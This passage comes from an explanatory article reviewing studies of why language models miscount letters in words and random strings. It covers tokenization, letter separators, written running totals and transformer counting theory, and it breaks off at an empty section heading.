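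That first conclusion seems to conflict with Llama 3.3's poor score on whether a word contains a letter, but the two tests required different kinds of answers. Edman and colleagues had the models answer yes or no, while Fu and colleagues had them list a word's letters with a count beside each, which is closer to spelling the word. In the printed example from Fu and colleagues, the list for "strawberry" omits the t. A model may recognize letters better when it can write them down one after another than when it has to judge one in a single pass.

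### Can correlations separate retrieval from counting?

Suppose one model counts perfectly but misses each occurrence of a letter 10 percent of the time. It will be right about 90 percent of the time for a letter that occurs once, 81 percent for two occurrences and 73 percent for three. A second model retrieves every letter but reports "1" for any letter it finds, so it is right only when the letter occurs once. Only the first model has a retrieval problem, but both do worse on repeated letters and long words, and both give counts that are too low.

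If a model rarely misses a letter that occurs once, independent misses would only roughly double its error rate when the letter occurs twice. Fu and colleagues found a much steeper rise, so random misses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A different retrieval problem could still produce this rise, since a model might know that "berry" contains an r without knowing that it contains two.

Fu and colleagues compared models' counts of letters that occur twice in one token with their counts of letters that occur once in each of two tokens. A model that lacks information about how many r's are in the token "berry" should have trouble only in the first case. The error rates were similar in both, which suggests that missing information about repeats within a token is not the main cause. This doesn't show that the models add badly. Fu and colleagues note that a model may default to "0" or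 "1" because those are the usual counts, which would produce the same pattern.

The evidence from word length is also ambiguous. Hiraoka and Inui found that length hardly affected spelling, while counting was worse for longer words in both CharBench and Fu and colleagues' test. Counting itself may be the weak point, but the difference could also come from how the letters are retrieved. A model that spells a word has a separate pass for each letter, while a model that gives a count directly has to recover all the relevant letters in one pass. A longer word could make that harder even if adding them up were easy.

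It is also hard to vary one property of a word while keeping the others fixed. In the first version of a counting test by Acharya and colleagues, word length alone predicted the right count 44 percent of the time, against 31 percent for always giving the most common answer, because a letter rarely occurs three times in a short word. After they balanced the lengths, the target letter alone predicted 46 percent of the counts, since about half of the questions with three occurrences asked about "e". The number of repeated letters in the word predicted 59 percent. To remove these shortcuts, they had to use only words with exactly two repeated letters and choose the target evenly from letters that occurred at every count. CharBench balances only word length, and Fu and colleagues chose their words at random, so in both tests the number of occurrences is still correlated with other properties that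 could make a word difficult.

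## Does separating the letters help if the model must answer at once?

If models miscount letters because tokens hide them, separating the letters should help even when a model has to answer without writing anything first. The two teams that disagree about tokenization tested this on different material. Xu and Ma used English words and found no consistent benefit. Zhang and colleagues used random strings built from two letters and found that separating the letters raised accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but the largest gains appeared only when the model also counted in writing.

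### English words

Xu and Ma tested models on words of 3 to 18 letters, averaging about nine. The models had to count a given letter in a word, say whether the word contained a string such as "raw", count all its letters, and count its different letters. GPT-4o scored between 82.4 and 92.0 percent on the four tasks. Llama 3 8B gave the right length for 74.6 percent of the words but the right count of a given letter for only 34.6 percent. It scored 58.2 percent on the yes-or-no question about strings, where guessing would give 50 percent.

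Xu and Ma exposed the letters in two ways. They typed dashes, spaces or commas between them, as in "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y". They also bypassed the tokenizer and entered the word as single-letter tokens without separators, leaving the rest of the question in its usual tokens. The second method requires control over the model's input tokens, so they presumably couldn't use it on GPT-4o, which outside researchers can use only by sending text.

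No separator improved every model, and single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lower. But Xu and Ma set a strict standard for accepting the tokenization explanation. Commas would have failed it if they had helped five models and hurt four, even though the five improvements would suggest that some models do worse because tokenization hides the letters.

Xu and Ma also altered the words in ten other ways, such as deleting a letter or shuffling all the letters, because they reasoned that a tokenizer must cut an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces. These tests are less informative, because a string such as "rasbretyrw" can still contain tokens of several letters, and the model can no longer use what it has learned about the spelling of "strawberry". One alteration replaces the letters in order with a, b, c and so on, supposedly without changing the answer, but in the printed example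 the first r of "strawberry" becomes c and the other two become h.

Hidden letters also don't easily explain many of the errors. The right answer was one for at least 78 percent of the words, so Llama 3 must have given a wrong count for more than half of those. In one printed example, it counted two a's in "confusable", but a model that overlooked a letter inside a token would have answered zero. Llama 3's accuracy also varied by about 30 points with the phrasing of the question, so the wording may have pushed it toward particular numbers, which separating the letters would not necessarily correct.

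### How direct were Xu and Ma's answers?

In the tokenization tests, Xu and Ma gave the models the plain question, allowed replies of up to 128 tokens, and extracted the last number from each reply. A model could give a bare number, a sentence, or brief reasoning followed by a number. Xu and Ma added the instruction "Directly answer the number" only later, as a baseline for comparing methods of reasoning.

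That comparison suggests that models did not always answer the plain question directly. Some were considerably more accurate when they could reply freely than when they had to give only a number, and Xu and Ma infer that these models sometimes reasoned first. Llama 3, however, answered the plain question about "confusable" in one short sentence, with the same wrong number it gave when told to answer directly. It found the single a only when told to reason, after which it wrote "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and counted.

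So the experiment mixed direct answers with written steps, in proportions that probably differed between models, which makes the negative result harder to interpret. The separated letters may not have helped with direct answers because the model couldn't count them in one pass, or with written steps because the model spelled the word correctly by itself anyway. A model that comments on every letter can also reach the 128-token limit before it gives its final answer.

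The benefit of reasoning was much clearer. Xu and Ma tried four reasoning methods, and all of them improved accuracy on all four tasks. The most dependable method had a model work through the question five times and took the most common answer. GPT-4o came close to 100 percent when given whole words, so it must have recovered the letters itself. Tokens evidently do not prevent a strong model from counting the letters of ordinary words when it can reason in writing before answering, but these results don't show how much tokens hinder a direct answer.

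Two further experiments support the same reading. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples that gave the reasoning before the answer, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 70.4 percent. The skill did not carry over to other tasks, and accuracy fell from 57.8 to 35.0 percent on counting different letters and from 74.6 to 64.4 percent on word length. In the second experiment, models specialized in programming failed when they answered in words but solved the tasks perfectly when they wrote a short Python program that a computer then ran. The program receives the word as individual characters and does the counting, so the model doesn't have to recover the letters or keep a total.

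### Random strings in four formats

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on strings of a's and b's. They generated 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges: 10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 letters. Each string appeared in four formats, shown here for "abbab".

| Format | What the model is given | How the tokenizer divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | abbab | Into pieces that often hold two to four letters |
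| Spaces | a b b a b | One letter per token, usually with a space attached |
| Commas | a, b, b, a, b | One letter per token, usually still joined to a space or comma |
| Quotation marks | "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | Each letter alone, with the punctuation in separate tokens |

There is a small exception in the last row, since GPT-4o mini's tokenizer can join the first letter to its opening quotation mark.

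The direct condition was stricter than Xu and Ma's, with a prompt to output "Result:" and the number. The written-steps condition used a different prompt, with instructions to go through the string, keep a counter and write out the process. The table gives the percentage of strings for which GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20, written steps | 20–30, direct | 20–30, written steps | 30–40, direct | 30–40, written steps |
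|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the longest strings, neither change does much alone. Putting each letter in quotation marks raises direct accuracy from 6.4 to 7.9 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Written steps on the plain string lower accuracy from 6.4 to 2.0 percent. Together, the two changes raise it to 56.1 percent. The benefit of separation with written steps exceeds its benefit without them by

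(56.1 − 2.0) − (7.9 − 6.4) = 54.1 − 1.5 = 52.6 points.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. The same calculation gives 59 points for counting the b's. The pattern also held when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings of e's and z's, where the interaction was 65 points for e and 59 for z.

Separating the letters improves direct answers so little at this length because GPT-4o mini cannot count the a's among 35 letters in one pass, even when they are separated. Its direct accuracy is only slightly above the 3 to 4 percent that Zhang and colleagues estimate for random guessing. The small gain of 1.5 points is therefore not evidence that the model could already identify the letters in the plain string.

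The drop caused by written steps is more surprising. To count a plain string in writing, the model must first write out its letters one by one, and it often loses some. In one printed reply, the string contained a run of five b's followed by three a's. The model listed three b's, skipped a position number, then listed only two a's, and its final count was one too low. It correctly counted the letters it had written. A direct answer does not need this copy and may at least come from a rough estimate of the total.

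Zhang and colleagues report lower accuracy with written steps in five of 24 comparisons for a's and b's, although they state that these steps improve counting in all cases. Four of the five involved plain strings longer than 20 letters. The fifth was a negligible drop, from 56.0 to 55.4 percent, for short strings with commas.

GPT-4o mini reached only 34.9 percent on the longest quoted strings when given the general instruction to think step by step, but this was a poor test of the model's own reasoning. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, prints the full prompt, which told the model to think step by step and, in the next sentence, to output the result directly.

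### Shorter strings

Separation helps direct answers when there are 10 to 20 letters. Quotation marks raise GPT-4o mini's accuracy in counting a's from 30.1 to 50.7 percent, and its accuracy for b, e and z by 25 to 34 points. These gains are large for a model that writes nothing before its answer, and are the best evidence in either experiment that hidden letters can cause errors in direct counting.

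Here too, separating the letters helps more when the model writes out its steps. The extra gain is still 30 points for a's but falls to between 9 and 10 points for e's and z's, partly because accuracy can't rise much further. With both changes, GPT-4o mini is right at least 96 percent of the time for every letter. The share of errors removed is less affected by this limit. For a's, separation removes about 29 percent of errors when the model answers directly and 94 percent when it writes out its steps.

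The best separator for direct answers varies. Commas work better than quotation marks for a's and b's in short strings, but worse for e's and z's. When models wrote out their steps, quotation marks were best for all four letters at every length. Some of the variation in direct answers may have nothing to do with finding letters, since the separator also mattered when Venkatesh had models count whole words.

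Even when every letter has its own token, some letters are harder to count than others. In the longest quoted strings, with written steps, GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly 56.1 percent of the time and the b's in the same strings 70.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues then mixed z, b, r and e in strings of 80 to 100 letters. With quotation marks, accuracy fell as the letters became more common in English, from 61.6 percent for z to 60.2 for b, 54.1 for r and 51.9 for e. The researchers suspect that the tokens for common letters carry other meanings that interfere with matching. For example, "a" is also a word. The small models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* also had more trouble with vowels than with consonants in ordinary words, though this may be because vowels repeat more often.

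### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen Turbo

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same strings, and the follow-up added Alibaba's Qwen Turbo. Both models were tested only with written steps. The table compares their percentage accuracy with GPT-4o mini's at counting a's in the longest strings.

| Format | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 50.6 | 16.2 |
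| Spaces | 10.9 | 76.1 | 31.1 |
| Commas | 28.1 | 91.4 | 59.2 |
| Quotation marks | 56.1 | 87.3 | 68.1 |

All three models do much better with separated letters, but full separation is not always best. Claude scored higher with commas than with quotation marks at every length and for both letters. For strings of 20 to 30 letters, its accuracy in counting b's was 97.9 percent with commas and 91.0 percent with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect two causes, the extra length and the unnecessary position numbers that Claude wrote when it received quoted letters, though its answer was right in the one printed example of such numbering. Letters joined to a space or comma were evidently clear enough for Claude, and isolating them completely didn't help further.

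Claude was also far more accurate than GPT-4o mini on plain strings. If tokens alone determined accuracy, two models that receive similar chunks of letters should perform similarly. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* shows that most models it examined divide such strings in nearly the same way, except for the GPT-4o family. The difference probably reflects how well each model has learned which letters those chunks contain, how accurately it copies them, or both.

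Separating the letters helped Claude and Qwen Turbo when they wrote out their counts. Neither model gave direct answers, so their results can't show whether separation would help as much, or at all, if a model had to answer at once.

The follow-up also tested o1, which reasons before it answers. On plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, it was right half the time. In one printed reply, it listed the letters with a running total and reached 27 instead of 26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more elaborate reasoning cannot make up for poor tokenization, citing GPT-4o mini's score of about 70 percent with quoted letters. That score is for counting b's, and the score for a's is 56.1 percent. They did not test o1 on separated letters, so we don't know how much these would help it. But o1's 50 percent on plain strings, compared with GPT-4o mini's 2 or 3 percent, suggests that stronger reasoning can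 overcome much of the difficulty.

They also propose a measure of "tokenization damage", which is the average difference in accuracy between inputs with separated units and inputs with merged ones:

damage = |average of (accuracy with separated letters − accuracy with merged letters)|.

When GPT-4o mini counts the a's in the longest strings, the largest difference between the plain string and any other format is 3.8 points with direct answers and 54.1 points with written steps, although the tokens in the question are the same in both cases. The measure therefore depends on the tokenizer, model and prompt together, and it can't show what share of the errors the tokenizer causes by itself. Because it takes the absolute value, it would also count any harm from separating the letters as damage from merged tokens.

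### Does writing explain the disagreement?

Separating the letters may help mainly when a model can count them in writing, which would reconcile the two experiments. GPT-4o mini's results for counting a's in strings of more than 20 letters fit this explanation well, and Xu and Ma found no consistent benefit in a test where many answers were probably direct.

The results on short strings do not fit the explanation that single-pass counting is the only obstacle. GPT-4o mini gained 21 to 34 points from separation on strings of 10 to 20 letters without writing anything before it answered. Most of Xu and Ma's words were no longer than that, and the letter in question usually occurred only once, so counting it in one pass should have been easier than counting the a's in a random string. If that explanation were right, separation should have helped at least as much with words.

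A better explanation also accounts for how well the model has already learned the letters. Common words appear in many contexts that give models clues to their spelling. A chunk such as "abaa" rarely appears in ordinary English, so a model has had little chance to learn which letters it contains. Separating the letters should help more with rare chunks than with common words, with or without written steps.

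GPT-4o mini's results elsewhere are consistent with this. Uzan and Pinter instructed it to reply only with the final number, and it counted a given letter correctly in 82.5 percent of strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. When it answered directly on Zhang and colleagues' plain strings of 10 to 20 letters, it was correct about 30 percent of the time. Showing it the letters could have raised its accuracy on Uzan and Pinter's strings by at most 17.5 percentage points.

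That comparison can't isolate familiarity, because the random strings were also longer and had more letters to count. Even with every letter in quotation marks, GPT-4o mini gave the right answer for only about half of the short a-and-b strings. So the random strings made both retrieval and counting harder. A cleaner test would pair each word with a random string of the same length, token count and number of target letters, and separate the letters of both.

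Results with written reasoning suggest the same thing. GPT-4o counted the letters in Xu and Ma's whole words almost perfectly when it reasoned, so separation could improve little. GPT-4o mini and Claude made many mistakes on unseparated random strings even with written steps, and separation helped both. These cases differ in both model and material, but the results make sense if GPT-4o could spell the words and the other two models could not reliably spell the strings.

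Familiarity also leaves some results unexplained. The small open-weight models in Xu and Ma's test had plenty of room to improve but showed no consistent gain from visible letters. Their wrong answers about letters that occurred only once suggest a problem with counting or with choosing a number. Yet in *Broken Tokens?*, single-letter tokens raised the score of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. That test used single-token words of 5 to 10 letters and asked how many times the most common letter occurred.

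Several differences could explain why this test found a benefit and Xu and Ma's did not. The whole word was in one token, so separating the letters could reveal more. The most common letter is more likely to repeat, which makes a default answer of "1" less useful. Without separation, Llama 3.1 was also much more accurate than Llama 3 was in Xu and Ma's test, so retrieval errors may have made up a larger share of its mistakes. The model replied freely here as well, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from written reasoning.

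In the same study, single-character tokens did not improve results on every spelling test. Llama 3.1's score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, fell from 68.0 to 52.7 percent when the input was split into single-character tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 9 points and OLMo 2 7B lost 6. The whole prompt was split this way, including the instructions, so the models may have had more trouble understanding the task.

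A sorting test in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* shows that a model can still fail when the letters are separated and it can write out its steps. GPT-4o mini had to put random letters in order and could show its work. With 5 to 10 letters, separation raised accuracy from 24.6 to 32.0 percent. With 15 to 20 letters, accuracy was about 1 percent or lower with or without separation. Separating the letters helps little if the model cannot carry out the written procedure. Digits were easier to sort, and separation helped more with them, raising accuracy from 56.2 to 84.4 percent for the shortest sequences.

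The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhang and colleagues' short strings show that hidden letters can cause errors in direct answers, which refutes a general claim that tokenization makes no difference. Xu and Ma's results show that exposing the letters of ordinary words does not reliably prevent errors, so we should not assume that every miscount of a familiar word comes from its tokens.

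### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4o mini and may not hold for current systems. The 2025 follow-up reprints the 2024 GPT-4o mini results, so it does not independently replicate them. Later studies have repeated parts of the design with newer models.

*Counting on Thinking*, from September 2026, is the closest test of direct counting with visible letters. Each target letter should add exactly one to the answer, wherever it appears. The researchers estimated how much each position actually added by relating the models' answers to the letters at each position. Across seven models, direct answers gave too much weight to letters near the end of the sequence. The researchers conclude that the models count reliably only when they write intermediate steps, though their architecture could in principle count without them. This supports the view that visible letters are not enough.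 However, the letters arrived one per turn of a conversation, and a model may give more weight to recent turns than it would to the last letters of a word.

Whether writing helps may also depend on what a model has to count. It did not typically help the models that Dai and Fan tested, but those models counted identical items, whereas GPT-4o mini had to pick out the a's from other letters.

For everyday questions, the evidence from recent models is more anecdotal. Rabe and colleagues collected screenshots on November 16, 2025, in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini gave wrong answers to variants of the strawberry question, including ones with misspelled and invented words. They describe the examples as a selection from a few attempts, so the screenshots cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The choice of words is still suggestive, because a model cannot have memorized the spelling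 or the answer for a word it has never seen. Rabe and colleagues also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers have trained recent models on the original question, so a correct count for "strawberry" can no longer show whether a model needs the letters separated.

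## Which errors remain once every letter has its own token?

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini strings of 30 to 40 letters, with each letter in its own token, and had it keep a running total. It still miscounted the a's in 44 percent of the strings. A token that holds a single letter has no hidden spelling, so these errors are better evidence of faulty counting than errors on whole words. They aren't proof, because a model can also copy a letter wrongly, misread the question, or work out the right count and then write a different one.

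### How far off the counts are

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each wrong answer was from the true number of a's in the strings of 30 to 40 letters. With plain strings, every error was an undercount, and some were large. When the letters were separated, some errors were overcounts. With each letter in quotation marks, the extreme errors disappeared, and most wrong answers were one to three too low.

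Their explanation for the errors on plain strings is that the model lacks information about which letters some tokens contain. If it counts no a's in a token such as "abaa", its total is three too low, whereas missing a separated letter lowers the total by only one. This accounts well for the smaller errors after separation. But letters inside longer tokens don't always lead to undercounts, since Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable", which has one.

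Zhang and colleagues attribute the small errors that remain to minor arithmetic mistakes. This is doubtful because most of the wrong totals are too low. Addition mistakes should make a total too high about as often as too low, but skipping a letter or failing to recognize a match can only lower it. Most of the remaining errors therefore look like omissions. However, the researchers don't specify whether they analyzed direct answers or written steps, and a direct answer that is two too low could be a rough estimate.

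### Wrong counts with other causes

Some models give a wrong number without any sign of having counted. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, for example, some small models answered "1" for almost every word. Such models may still do this when each letter has its own token.

Other number preferences are harder to notice. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model, counted the items in lists of common words. At odd lengths, its accuracy fell to 5, 25 and 0 percent. If the model were overlooking items, odd and even lists should be affected alike, so it was probably biased toward even numbers when producing its answer. Venkatesh found a related problem in which later layers overwrote a correct count.

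An error can also arise after the model has finished computing. A forward pass produces a score for every possible next token, and the software may then pick at random among the likely ones. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, suggests holding the scores fixed and changing only how the token is selected. If the error disappears when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the model's count was right and the random selection caused the error.

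*Counting on Thinking* offers cleaner evidence of faulty counting because the models had to name the more frequent of two letters rather than give a number. Letters near the end influenced their direct answers too much. A preference for certain numbers can't explain this bias, so the counting itself seems to be at fault.

### Common and rare letters

In strings of 80 to 100 quoted letters, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6 percent of the time and e only 51.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the other meanings that common letters carry.

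Accuracy seems to be higher for the two rarer letters, z and b, than for the two more common ones, r and e, since the gap appears with both quotation marks and commas. Each letter occurred more than 20 times per string on average. With commas, accuracy was 36.0 percent for z, 36.6 for b, 28.3 for r and 24.3 for e. The results don't establish an order within either pair, because chance alone could produce the small gaps between z and b or between r and e if the test used 1,000 strings, as the main experiment did.

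The explanation is less convincing. If attention has more trouble matching common letters, direct answers should suffer most, because a single pass has to match every occurrence at once. The main experiment offers a way to check this. The table gives the rarer letter's advantage, in percentage points, when every letter was in quotation marks.

| String length | z over e, direct | z over e, written steps | b over a, direct | b over a, written steps |
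|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +7.6 | −0.3 |
| 20–30 | −1.9 | +4.5 | +14.4 | +8.4 |
| 30–40 | −2.0 | +4.1 | +4.7 | +14.7 |

When answering directly, the model was not consistently more accurate on z than on e, although e is the most common letter in English and z is among the rarest. It was less accurate on a than on b, perhaps because "a" is also a word, but that can't explain the results for e. The advantage for z appears only in the longer strings and with written steps, where the model could also miscopy a letter or lose its place.

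Zhang and colleagues used the frequency of letters in English text, which may not be the relevant frequency either. A model receives most e's inside longer tokens, so how often "e" appeared as a token by itself in training depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. A better test would compare many letters and symbols by the frequency of their own tokens.

### Counting in a single pass

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can count letters without going through them one by one. It does this using attention. At each position, the model assigns weights to the positions it can see and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. The weights add up to one.

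Suppose the model gives each of the ten letters in "s t r a w b e r r y" a weight of 1/10 and represents each letter by a one in that letter's slot and zeros in all the others. The average then contains 3/10 in the slot for r and 1/10 in the slot for each of the other seven letters.

To turn 3/10 into 3, the model also needs the length of the word. It can't get the length from the average, because "strawberrystrawberry", with six r's among 20 letters, gives the same fraction. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of doubling to show that a layer without positional information can compute proportions but can't count.

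Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, describe a way around the problem:

1. The model marks the first letter, so that the mark occurs exactly once.
2. Uniform attention gives the mark a value of 1/10 and the slot for r a value of 3/10.
3. Later parts of the network learn to convert the two values into a count, which amounts to dividing them: (3/10) ÷ (1/10) = 3.

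For the doubled word, the values are 1/20 and 6/20, and the result is 6, as it should be.

Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can count perfectly by pooling letters in this way if every token in the vocabulary has its own slot. Large language models have far more tokens than slots, so some tokens' representations must overlap. But counting letters mainly requires the model to keep a few dozen letter tokens apart, so a shortage of slots is unlikely to explain a miscount of "strawberry" when its letters are separated.

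They also analyze a counting method in which attention selects the matching tokens. If the question ends with "r", that r can attend only to itself and the three r's in the word, giving each a weight of 1/4. The model inverts 1/4 to get 4, then subtracts 1 for the r in the question.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found signs of similar pooling in trained models. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to count short records scattered through a long text. Just before the models answered directly, some of their attention heads, the units that assign the weights, spread their attention across most of the records at once. Switching off 32 of these heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answers by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, compared with 4 percent for random heads in the same layers. The experiment involved whole records, so it doesn't show that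 the models count letters in the same way.

### Constant depth does not rule out counting

Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't count by internal computation alone because it has a fixed number of layers. They also place transformers in a class of problems called TC⁰ and cite this as a reason transformers can't count.

Counting is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, using more gates for longer inputs. Each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. To count the r's in a ten-letter word such as "strawberry", a circuit can use ten gates side by side. The first checks for at least one r, the second for at least two, and so on. For "strawberry", the first three gates turn on and the other seven stay off, so the count is 3. A longer word needs more gates, but the number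 of layers stays the same.

TC⁰ is an upper limit on what transformers with bounded precision can compute, so counting being in TC⁰ doesn't prove that a transformer can count. The construction by Yehudai and colleagues proves that a sufficiently wide one can. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people have designed transformers that count, but object that these don't count inductively, by adding one item at a time. That description is fair, but counting correctly doesn't require induction.

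Boman separates what an architecture can compute from what a trained model has learned. Even if a proof shows that some set of weights can count, training may not produce those weights, so a trained model's failure doesn't show that the architecture can't count. When a large model fails on words of ordinary length, the cause is probably what it learned rather than its number of layers.

### Why longer strings are harder

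With uniform attention, the values for three and four r's differ by 1/10 in a ten-letter word but by only 1/100 in a string of 100 letters. If the model's calculations are noisy, neighboring counts therefore become harder to tell apart as the string grows.

When the model attends only to matching letters, the difficulty depends on the count. The gap between the values for k and k + 1 is

1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)).

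When a network represents a count n as the fraction 1/n, the fractions for 3 and 4 differ by 1/12, but those for 30 and 31 differ by only 1/930. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that converts these fractions into counts must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a network of fixed size can't convert them accurately for texts of unlimited length.

They also derive a limit that applies to any number of layers. Suppose one text repeats a single token many times, and another repeats a very similar token but ends with the first one. The correct count of the final token is large in the first text and one in the second, but the model represents the two texts almost identically. It has to magnify this small difference into a large one, and the longer the texts, the more it has to magnify. If the model's weights have a fixed maximum size, its error on at least one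 such text must eventually grow.

None of these limits should stop a large model from handling a ten-letter word, but in practice models fail much sooner. Shan and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning in 12 models or pairs of models. In texts of only about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100 percent for three records, 30 percent for ten and 0 percent for 20. The texts were about equally long, so accuracy fell because there were more records to count. Dai and Fan found that counting collapses abruptly beyond a capacity that varies a hundredfold between models. This doesn't look like the result of a small, independent chance of missing each item, which would lower accuracy gradually.

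Yehudai and colleagues also asked four 2024 models with two to four billion parameters for direct counts. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B did much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors, though these also increased. The researchers credit the better results to training on code, mathematics and logic, but they didn't vary the training data to test this. They call the remaining decline an inherent property of the architecture. The wide gap between models of similar size suggests that training matters a great deal at the lengths they tested.

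### What models learn about counting

Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to count on strings of up to 50 identical tokens and tested them on positions 51 to 100. In the basic version of the task, some models were perfect up to 50 and scored zero beyond it. Adding the sequence of numbers from 1 to 100 to their training data did not help. The models learned to recite the sequence but didn't connect the new numbers to larger quantities.

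Results improved when the count could begin at any number, so that the models practiced writing every number up to 100 without seeing more than 50 items. The best four-layer model then scored almost 99 percent on the longer strings, while models with other ways of encoding position scored between 46 and 84 percent. Even the best type failed when the strings were four times as long as in training. Two older kinds of network, which update an internal state after each item, handled the basic extension beyond 50 with a single layer. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

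Another task in the same study is closer to counting letters. Each string contained up to ten kinds of token, and the model had to count the earlier tokens that matched the current one. The test strings were longer than the training strings, but no individual count exceeded ten. Four-layer models reached at least 98 percent accuracy with four of the five ways of encoding position. They reached 52.5 percent with the fifth, rotary position embedding, which many current language models use, including the Llama and Qwen families.

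Chang and Bisk suspect that rotary embeddings favor recent tokens, making it hard to weight every match equally. This would fit the finding in *Counting on Thinking* that late letters have too much influence, though neither study shows that rotary embeddings cause that bias in large models.

Failure to count beyond familiar quantities can't explain a wrong count for "strawberry", because any model will have encountered groups of three. It is more relevant to errors on random strings with 15 or 20 a's. A language model has seen those numbers many times but may have had little practice matching them to that many scattered letters.

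### Errors in a written running total

A model that writes down a running total doesn't have to count everything in one pass. When GPT-4o mini went through a list of quoted letters, it typically wrote each letter's position, the letter itself, whether it matched the target, and the current total.

The model may skip a letter or read one twice, judge a match wrongly, or write the wrong total. In Zhang and colleagues' printed reply with the missing position number, the error came from lost letters, not the addition. Yehudai and colleagues describe similar problems in Gemma 2 2B, which lost track of positions, inserted tokens that weren't in the input, and sometimes wrote as if it had run a computer program. Its accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences.

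Small error rates add up. Shan and colleagues point out that if each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − γ)^N.

Applying the formula to Zhang and colleagues' results gives a rough error rate per letter. The calculation treats each letter as one step, uses the middle of each length range, and ignores mistakes that cancel out.

| Letter counted, in quotation marks | Letters in the string | Accuracy with written steps | Implied errors per 100 letters |
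|---|---|---|---|
| a, mixed with b | 10–20 | 96.8% | 0.2 |
| a, mixed with b | 20–30 | 81.6% | 0.8 |
| a, mixed with b | 30–40 | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| e, mixed with z | 30–40 | 70.7% | 1.0 |
| z, mixed with e | 30–40 | 74.8% | 0.8 |
| e, mixed with z, b and r | 80–100 | 51.9% | 0.7 |
| z, mixed with e, b and r | 80–100 | 61.6% | 0.5 |

If the error rate per step had stayed the same as in the shortest strings, the model would have counted the a's correctly in about 93 percent of the strings of 30 to 40 letters. It was right for 56 percent, so the individual steps must have become less reliable as the input and the reply grew. Length can't be the only reason, because the implied error rates for e and z were lower in the much longer strings that mixed four letters.

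One possible reason is that a string made from only two different letters contains more runs such as "aaaa", where it is easy to lose one's place. This would fit Dai and Fan's explanation for why written notes don't help with identical items. Another is that the target makes up about half of a two-letter string but only a quarter of a four-letter one, so the running total changes less often in the latter. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping the number of targets fixed and varying only whether they are adjacent.

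The table also shows that letter frequency has a small effect per letter. In the longest strings, the error rates for z and e differ by about two errors per thousand letters, which over 90 letters is enough to produce the gap of almost ten percentage points.

Written reasoning helps newer models too, with the same weakness in long texts. Across the 12 comparisons by Shan and colleagues, it raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, for example, Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly 36.7 percent of the time when it answered directly and every time when it reasoned first. In texts of about 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 33.3 to 43.3 percent. The longer texts still required only five additions, so the extra errors probably came from finding the records.

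As the models wrote the list, their attention moved from one record to the next. In a test on Qwen3-8B with ten records, the researchers could identify the current place in the count from the model's activations 98 percent of the time during written reasoning. When the model answered directly, they could identify it from activations at the records only 46 percent of the time. Writing seems to help the model find items one by one and distinguish neighboring counts.

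### Counting in parts

A model can also split a long list into parts, count each part directly and add the results. Shan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Hasani and colleagues examine how models combine these partial counts when the input is already divided.

The parts have to be small enough for the model to count them almost perfectly. GPT-4o mini gave the right direct answer for about half of the strings of 10 to 20 quoted letters. If it divided 36 letters into three groups of 12 and had a 50.7 percent chance of counting each group correctly, it would get all three right only about 13 percent of the time:

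0.507³ ≈ 0.13.

This is slightly better than the 7.9 percent it got by counting 30 to 40 letters directly, but far below the 56.1 percent it got with a running total. Groups of three or four would probably work better, since the median direct accuracy for three records was perfect in Shan and colleagues' test.

A running total is the extreme case of splitting the letters into parts, with one letter in each part. Larger parts need fewer written steps, so the model has fewer chances to lose its place, but each part is harder to count directly. The best size therefore depends on the model. If the model has to split the letters itself, it can also leave out a letter at a boundary or include one twice.

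### A strawberry transcript

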